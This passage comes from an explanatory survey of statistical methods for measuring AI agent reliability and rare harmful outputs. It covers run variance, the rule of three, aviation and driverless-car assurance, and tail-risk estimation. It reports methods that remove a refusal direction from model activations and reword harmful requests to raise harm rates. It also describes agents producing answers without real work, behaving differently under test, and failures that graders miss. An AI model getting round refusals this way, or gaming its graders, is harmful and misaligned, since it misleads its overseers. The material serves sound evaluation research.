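Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the size of the improvement. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Developers often announce gains of 2 or 3 points after a single run, which could easily be luck on a benchmark like this one.

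Run-to-run variation can also change how models rank. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions, running each question ten times per model. It then simulated single-run tests by picking one run per question at random. The single-run ranking differed from the ranking over all ten runs 29.3% of the time. Swaps were likely because the top two models were only about 2 points apart, as were the bottom two.

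Measures of consistency are also noisy. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice with the same settings. Its result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of 87 tasks in the first round, and on 46.0% of 50 tasks taken from those 87 in the second. Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but give only a rough idea of how inconsistent it is.

### Accuracy and reliability in the Princeton study

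Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to measure reliability. Their study divides it into four dimensions, which are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency covers actions and the use of time and money as well as outcomes. Robustness covers their tests with rewordings, tool faults and format changes. None of the four dimensions covers adversarial attacks.

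The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

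Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

The individual scores show more variety:

- Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but carried them out in different orders.
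- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how much.
- Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they got no better at telling which particular tasks they had failed.
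- Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which is bad news for anyone who wants an agent to pay bills.

Accuracy and reliability are different kinds of score, so comparing them takes some care. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of the reason is that an agent can earn points for consistency by failing every time. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its consistency score falls even though it has become much more useful.

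The study also used only one set-up per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks, and its models predate GPT-6 and the current Claude generation. The Princeton team found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including by visiting websites that host copies of the questions and answers. It closed these routes for the final version.

### A score that counted unanimous tasks

The study's outcome-consistency score had an error that shows how much can depend on a small choice in a formula. Princeton's *Methodology* page from March 2026 gives the original version. For a task with K runs and an observed success rate p̂:

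**consistency = 1 − σ̂² / (p̂(1 − p̂) + ε), with negative results set to 0**

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. σ̂² is the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and p̂, divided by K − 1. Every outcome is either 0 or 1, so the squared differences always add up to K · p̂(1 − p̂). That gives:

**σ̂² = K / (K − 1) · p̂(1 − p̂)**

If any runs disagree, p̂(1 − p̂) cancels out of the fraction and leaves K/(K − 1), apart from the negligible effect of ε. With five runs this is 1.25, so the score is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the last step turns into 0. If all the runs agree, σ̂² is zero and the score is 1. Each task therefore scores either 1 or 0, and a task with four successes in five runs counts the same as one with three. The average over tasks is the share of tasks on which all runs agree.

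Four readers spotted the problem independently, and Princeton replaced the formula with:

**consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²**

This gives 1 when all runs agree, 0.36 for four successes in five, 0.04 for three in five and 0 for an even split. The old score was meaningful but much stricter than its description suggested. The low consistency figures from the earlier version are best read as the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

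The corrected score depends on the number of runs. Agent B, which solves each task 80% of the time, would score 0.36 with a very large number of runs but about 0.49 on average with five, because the runs in a small sample are more likely to all agree by chance. This is fine for Princeton's stated aim of describing the observed runs, but scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

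### Does consistency signal correctness?

An agent's owner might take consistent behavior as a sign that the agent is right. Yagubyan's office agents did succeed more often when their sequences of tool calls matched closely across runs. Mehta tested the idea on a larger scale, with 8,000 runs by agents using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. These agents searched for documents, read them and answered a question.

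Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the model's ten runs on it used at most two different action sequences, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on consistent questions and 41% to 65% of the time on inconsistent ones.

Much of this gap comes from question difficulty, since easy questions tend to produce both similar runs and right answers. To separate the two effects, Mehta grouped the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among questions of similar difficulty, consistency was still strongly linked to correctness for Gemini, but only weakly for GPT-5 and Llama, and not at all for Claude, which was consistent and right on most questions anyway.

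On the hardest questions the relationship seemed to reverse, but only under the stricter of two grading rules. Under that rule, three of the four models were right 4 to 6 points less often when they were consistent. It marked 52 of the 61 consistent answers to hard questions wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under the looser rule, which accepts answers with enough words in common with the key, all four models did 9 to 16 points better on hard questions when they were consistent.

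The grouping probably contributed to the reversal. Mehta defined hard questions as those that the models usually got wrong under the original grading rule, so a question would end up in the hard group if the rule kept rejecting correct answers to it. Each comparison also included only 9 to 24 questions, and only one person checked the disputed answers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that consistency is a bad sign on hard tasks. But the other 70% of the 52 cases were real errors, in which a model repeatedly followed much the same path to a wrong answer.

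Repeated errors limit what an operator can gain from running an agent several times. Taking the most common answer from three runs improved accuracy by 2 points at most. Requiring all three runs to agree before accepting an answer worked better. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from 74% to 82% on single runs to 87% to 88% on the accepted questions, but it left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

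Agreement between runs was still a better warning sign of failure than the models' stated confidence. Mehta measured how often each would rank a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, where guessing would score 0.5. Agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74, and stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the Princeton results suggest that newer ones judge their own chances somewhat better.

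The shop owner could use the same method by having the assistant prepare each payment three times and send it only if all three versions match. This would catch many random slips, such as a digit miscopied in one run, but it would not help if an email gave the wrong account number and all three runs used it.

A result that repeats may still be unsound. Sediqin and colleagues reran tasks, re-graded the saved work, traced where the answers came from, and compared each agent's final report with what had happened. On Agents' Last Exam, agents produced the right value with no sign of having calculated it in 1 of 22 official passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 19 of 84 official passes in the repeated tasks survived all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did, and inconsistency between runs was the most common reason there for failing the checks.

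## How much can a record of clean tests prove?

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. For example, an agent that fails 2% of its tasks has about a 60% chance of completing 25 of them without a failure. A clean record can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under four assumptions that tests of agents often violate: the tests are independent, they resemble the agent's real work, the agent stays the same, and the grader detects every failure.

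### The rule of three

Suppose the shop owner's assistant completes n test tasks without a wrong payment. If it fails each task with probability p, and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

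**95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n**

The rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so after 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%. The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence, and at 90% it would be 2.3. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control policies trained by trial and error, uses the 90% version and needs about 45 clean episodes for a limit of 5%.

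The table shows how many clean tests it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below each of three limits. The last column converts each limit into failures per month for an agent that does a million tasks a month.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures a month at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
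| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure of 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, and notes that AdvBench, a safety benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough. A test of that size is useful for a behaviour that occurs in a few percent of cases. But a limit of 1 in 100 is nearly worthless for a payment agent with a million tasks a month, because it would still allow up to 10,000 harmful ones.

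The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand. A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so testers aiming for a limit of 1 in 100 would need 473 tests instead of 299.

### A thousand tasks, thirty runs each

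Repeating tasks is an easy way to lengthen a clean record. Suppose testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from the assistant's real work, run each one 30 times and see no failures. If the 30,000 runs were independent, the limit would be 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

But the assistant may fail every time on some kinds of task, such as invoices in a foreign currency. Let q be the share of such tasks in its real work. The testers see a clean record only if none of their 1,000 tasks is of this kind, which has a probability of (1 − q)^1,000. This puts the upper limit on q at about 3/1,000. Running each task 30 times doesn't lower the limit, because a single run of such a task would already expose the problem. At that limit, an agent with a million tasks a month would fail 3,000 times rather than 100.

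Repeating each task is more useful when the difficult tasks fail only occasionally. If they fail 1% of the time, 30 runs of one of them have a 26% chance of including a failure, compared with 1% for a single run. The limit on the overall failure rate is then about 1.2 in 10,000, nearly as good as with 30,000 independent tests. However, the testers don't know which pattern their agent follows, and the limit that holds for every pattern is 3 in 1,000. Extra runs cannot lower that limit, for much the same reason that they cannot reduce the between-task part of a score's variance.

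*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between tasks and repeats. It assumes that prompts are independent of each other, but allows repeated outputs for one prompt to depend on each other in any way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that each step within a run depends on what came before, so a run with 50 tool calls does not count as 50 independent tests.

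Failures can also cluster across different tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, mention software in which one failure corrupts the internal state and makes the next more likely. For example, an assistant that saved a wrong account number in its memory would keep paying the wrong account until somebody corrected the entry.

AI developers' published results often lack the information needed for the rule of three. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts is a number of independent tests. A "0%" reported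 without counts is even harder to interpret, because it could be rounded down from four failures in 1,000 tests. The paper examined only one document per developer, so it cannot show how common these practices are.

### Unfamiliar work, updates and missed failures

The rule of three also assumes that each kind of task is as common in the test as in real use. If the test leaves out a share m of the agent's work, a clean record provides no information about that share, and the upper limit on the failure rate becomes roughly m + 3/n. With 2% of the work missing, the limit is 2.3% after 1,000 clean tests and still about 2% after a million. The assumption also fails if the agent behaves differently under test, or if there is an attacker, who can make a one-in-a-million email arrive every day.

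A clean record applies to one version of an agent. Bensalem and colleagues say the failure probabilities have to be estimated again from fresh runs when a developer updates or replaces the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time. If an assistant fails its 900th test, then passes 100 more after the developer fixes it, the new version has 100 clean tests rather than 999.

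Finally, the 3/n limit holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects a random fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(n · d), so a grader that catches 60% of failures raises the limit from 3/n to 5/n. Testers can estimate d by planting runs that contain known failures. But graders do not usually miss failures at random. A grader that reads only the assistant's final report would never detect that the assistant had forwarded the mailbox to a stranger, so no number of clean tests would limit the probability of that failure.

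Vague failure records can mislead an assessor even when the count is right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a driverless car should intervene. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that logs that record a failure without its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The shop owner's equivalent would be a log that did not distinguish rejecting a real invoice from paying a fake one.

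### Aircraft and driverless cars

Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before LLM agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to this standard. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy of the software, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

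A popular answer at the time was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli objected that there was no good reason to assume independence, because programming errors come from faulty human reasoning, whereas hardware breakdowns follow the laws of physics. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as the voting was supposed to save. Bensalem and colleagues see a similar problem with using different language models to check each other, because leading models share much of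 their training data.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but run quickly under test. A program that handles one input a day could reach their standard in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Office agents are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because testers can run many copies at once and few office tasks need a failure rate near 10⁻⁹. Three million short runs may well be affordable, but finding three million separate, realistic tasks and grading them correctly is probably harder.

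Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

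That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate at the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. More common events are much easier to test. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million crash-free miles, about a month of driving.

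On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), replying in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, said that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all, and a large fleet can be on public roads only after someone has allowed it. Similarly, a company with millions of users could collect three million agent tasks very quickly, but its users would suffer any failures that occurred during those tasks.

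### Even odds of another clean record

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but an owner may prefer to know how likely the agent is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this probability with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior (a set of beliefs about the failure rate) and updates it after seeing the test results.

Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. The probability of no failure during a period t is then e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing about the software might treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After a clean period t₀, Bayes' theorem turns this flat prior into the density t₀ · e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging e^(−λt) over that density gives:

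**probability of a further clean period t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of another clean record of the same length. If we count tasks instead of hours, an assistant that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure has about a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 tasks without one. Its chance of completing a month of a million tasks without a failure is about 0.1%.

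Littlewood and Strigini admitted that a flat prior is unrealistic, since an engineer usually knows something about the software. They therefore considered an observer who did have prior beliefs, and who concludes after 1,000 clean hours that the software has a 50% chance of running another million hours without failure. In one example, this observer must have put the chance of a million clean hours at 46% before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

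### What strong prior evidence can do

If prior belief matters this much, good evidence about a system's design should reduce the testing it needs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) showed how to include such evidence without exaggerating it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the least confidence after testing.

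For a clean record, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates, the design goal ε and a value just above the required limit p. With θ as the assessor's starting confidence in the design goal, Bayes' theorem gives:

**confidence after n clean tests = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]**

With θ (the starting confidence) at 90%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, though the comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently. For the payment assistant, with a design goal of 1 in a million and a required limit of 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives about 7,500 clean tests if θ is 90% and 52,000 if θ is 10%.

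A starting confidence of 90% needs evidence from outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, ideally without machine learning. The assessor should also check what fraction of similar systems that passed the same verification proved free of safety faults after long use. For the shop owner, a short program that blocks payments to unlisted accounts could qualify, if the assistant cannot bypass it. Nobody can verify the language model this way, so it would not qualify.

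Littlewood and Strigini doubted that design evidence could ever be strong enough for the most demanding requirements. They knew of no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Even if ten out of ten similar projects had met their targets, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh only an 11/12 chance of doing so. Mathematical proofs have a different weakness. They apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A proof that the payment program accepts only listed accounts does not help if someone has tampered with the list.

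The savings also disappear once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the classical method needed 5 billion. Testing cannot justify a limit stricter than the design goal, because the assessor's starting statement gives no reason to believe in anything better.

Changing a system also removes much of the benefit. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and the manufacturer then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the original needed. This is because the assessor was 90% confident in the original's design but has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the original. An agent's developer would face this problem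 with every change of model.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

A very long clean record can be a bad sign. Suppose an assessor of the payment assistant requires a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and considers three possibilities:

- The assistant is good and fails once in 100,000 tasks (75% probability).
- The assistant is not good enough and fails slightly more than once in 10,000 tasks (24%).
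- The assistant is not good enough, but the test is too easy or the grader too lax ever to reveal a failure (1%).

After 30,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the assistant is good rises from 75% to 96%. After 300,000 it falls to 79%, and after a million it is below 1%. Confidence falls because even a good assistant would be expected to fail about ten times in a million tests, while a broken test always produces a clean record.

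Salako and Zhao found this rise and fall in a more general model, in which the assessor is not certain that tests are independent. If the software might contain no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling, because faultless software could also produce an endless clean record. They think a simple nuclear protection system could be faultless, but not a driverless car, which relies on machine learning. In their driverless-car example, an assessor who sees a few failures followed by enough successful miles can end up more confident than one who never sees a failure.

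## Can rare failures be estimated before they happen?

Testers can often estimate rare failures in advance by measuring how close each input comes to causing one. An ordinary test records only a pass or a failure, but an email that caused no wrong payment in one run may still cause one per thousand runs. Several recent methods measure these small probabilities, and some extrapolate from them to failures that nobody has seen yet. Most of the evidence comes from single answers by small models, with much less from agents.

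### A probability for every query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a certain behaviour. For the payment assistant, this is f(x), the probability that a run on input x fails. Testers can estimate it by running the same input many times. If an email leads to a wrong payment in 3 of 1,000 runs, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%, but a single test run would almost certainly miss the failure.

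A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole text reply without sampling it. But the result covers only that exact wording, and the same harmful content can appear in many others.

Wu and Hilton made an early attempt at this kind of estimate in 2024, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits them with formalising the problem. They asked how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one on random inputs. Only the input was random, because the model always chose its top token. Jones and colleagues also allow for randomness in the output.

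### From a thousand emails to a hundred thousand

Suppose testers have estimated the elicitation probability of a wrong payment for 999 typical emails. The highest is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. If they ran each of the ten riskiest emails once, they would see no failure about 97% of the time. Jones and colleagues' method forecasts how risky the worst email will be in a much larger set:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, **ψ = −ln(−ln p)**. A probability of 0.1% becomes −1.93, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. Scores can take any value, so every forecast converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
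2. Estimate how rare each of the ten highest scores is. With 999 emails, about 1 in 1,000 should reach the highest score and 10 in 1,000 the tenth highest.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, **ln S = aψ + b**, where S is the share of emails that reach the score ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of emails in deployment. This gives **ψ = −(ln n + b) / a**, which converts back to a probability through **p = e^(−e^(−ψ))**.

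If the other eight points lie exactly on the line between the highest and the tenth, a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. For 100,000 emails, ln n is 11.51, so ψ is −0.72 and p is 13%.

| Emails in deployment | Forecast for the riskiest email |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the share of values above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. The main evidence that models' scores follow this pattern is that the line fitted Jones and colleagues' data reasonably well, since the theory does not prove that a given model's scores will.

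The same line can forecast the share of queries above some risk level, or the chance of at least one bad output when a model answers n queries once each.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the highest risk in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

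Across all sample sizes tested, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and actual probabilities was below 2 percentage points.

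These tests used the probability of one exact sentence. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest risk among up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest risk was below 50% in the small sample of queries but above 50% in the large one, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four.

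The study also used multiple-choice questions about whether an AI system should, for example, resist being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The questions were the closest the study came to agent behaviour, but the model only chose an answer and took no action.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking longer forecasts would have been too expensive.

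### When the line bends

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

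A forecast can be too low because the highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or because deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one email in 20,000 is a forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank account. A sample of 999 emails has a 95% chance of containing no such letter, while 100,000 emails would contain about five. If the assistant's response to ordinary invoices is a poor guide to its response to forged letters, no formula applied to the 999 emails can predict the risk.

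Sampling noise, by contrast, usually makes the forecast too high. The method assigns the top score a fixed rarity, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is on average rarer than that. The forecast therefore tends to rise too fast, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. They fine-tuned a small model so that its highest risk scores lay closer to the line, which reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and hardly changed the model otherwise. However, training a model to improve a score can make the score less meaningful. For example, the model could learn to put the offensive word later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

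### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark, such as one for help with a phishing email. None used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

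| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the second column, Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 replies was harmful, not the share of all replies that were harmful.

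Counting this way also makes the result sensitive to grading errors. Another language model graded the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests that received only harmless replies. The same error rate for every model cannot explain the whole result, because Olmo-3-7B would then have scored much higher than 17.9%. But the grader may make more mistakes on some models' replies than on others', so the exact percentages are uncertain.

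### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Ten thousand replies per query is expensive, and it is still too few to measure a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration:

**estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ h(y) · p(y) / q(y)**

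The sum runs over k replies from the unsafe copy. For each reply y, h(y) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not, p(y) is the probability that the original model would write it, and q(y) is the probability that the unsafe copy would. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the reply's weight.

Suppose only one reply is harmful, and the original model writes it with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe copy with probability 0.2. In 500 samples, the original would probably never produce it, while the copy would produce it about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true probability.

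Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model that refuses less often. They average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) separately over harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the copy. If the copy differs too much from the original, its harmful replies will be ones the original would almost never write. To address this, they mix the two models' token probabilities, or let the copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest.

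Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities much smaller than 1 in 10,000, and some of their estimates are far below one in a million.

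### The effect of rewording

The researchers then had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

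Direct sampling also shows that the risk depends on wording. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings, each chosen from 25. Choosing the worst exaggerates the effect on a typical user, but a service with millions of users will receive many wordings of the same request. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the request is safe in general.

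Averaging over wordings helps. Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewordings at random, and the estimates for 30% of them predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well. The test was fairly easy because the split probably put different wordings of the same request in both groups. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with Jones and colleagues' method, which relied mostly on the probability of a single handwritten answer.

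### Limits with a guarantee

The methods described so far produce estimates, which can be wrong by an unknown amount. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm, given the grader's definition of harm. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies it finds.

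If the program finds one harmful reply with a probability of 0.0001 and another with a probability of 0.00003, the total probability of harm is at least 0.00013, because any other harmful replies can only add to it. The search can use unreliable guesses about where to look, because a bad guess makes this lower bound less informative but still correct.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B answered a question about making an explosive, and a grader checked the replies for any of three chemical names. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search showed that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies, which gave an upper limit of about 5% on that probability.

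A lower limit on the rate of harm can disprove a claim that a model is safe, but it cannot support one. If a developer claims that harm occurs less than once in a billion replies, a lower limit of 4 in 10 million disproves the claim. Showing that harm is rare requires an upper limit, which Nazeri and colleagues still get from ordinary sampling, using a method closely related to the rule of three.

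Davidov and colleagues provide a more useful guarantee, a predicted lower bound on how many replies a model will give to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For example, a bound of 200 means that the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than the 200th. If the replies are independent and there is exactly a 90% chance that this bound holds, the probability that any given reply is unsafe is about 1 in 1,900.

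Davidov and colleagues first train a separate model to predict the number of replies. They then compare its predictions with real outcomes on prompts not used in training, and adjust the bounds until they hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. This second step is a form of conformal prediction, whose guarantees hold even if the underlying predictions are poor. Many prompts never produce an unsafe reply within the testing budget, so they borrow methods from medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

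The guarantee applies to any language model, but only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also holds only on average across prompts, so an owner could not pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds were correct.

A 90% guarantee is also much too weak for payments, and a stricter one needs much more data. An experiment with Llama 3.2 1B had about 20,000 prompts for the adjustment step. With that many prompts, even in the best case, Davidov and colleagues' formula allows the true share of correct bounds to be up to about 3 percentage points below the target, at 95% confidence. Reducing this margin to 0.1 points would take about 21 million prompts.

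### Longer runs

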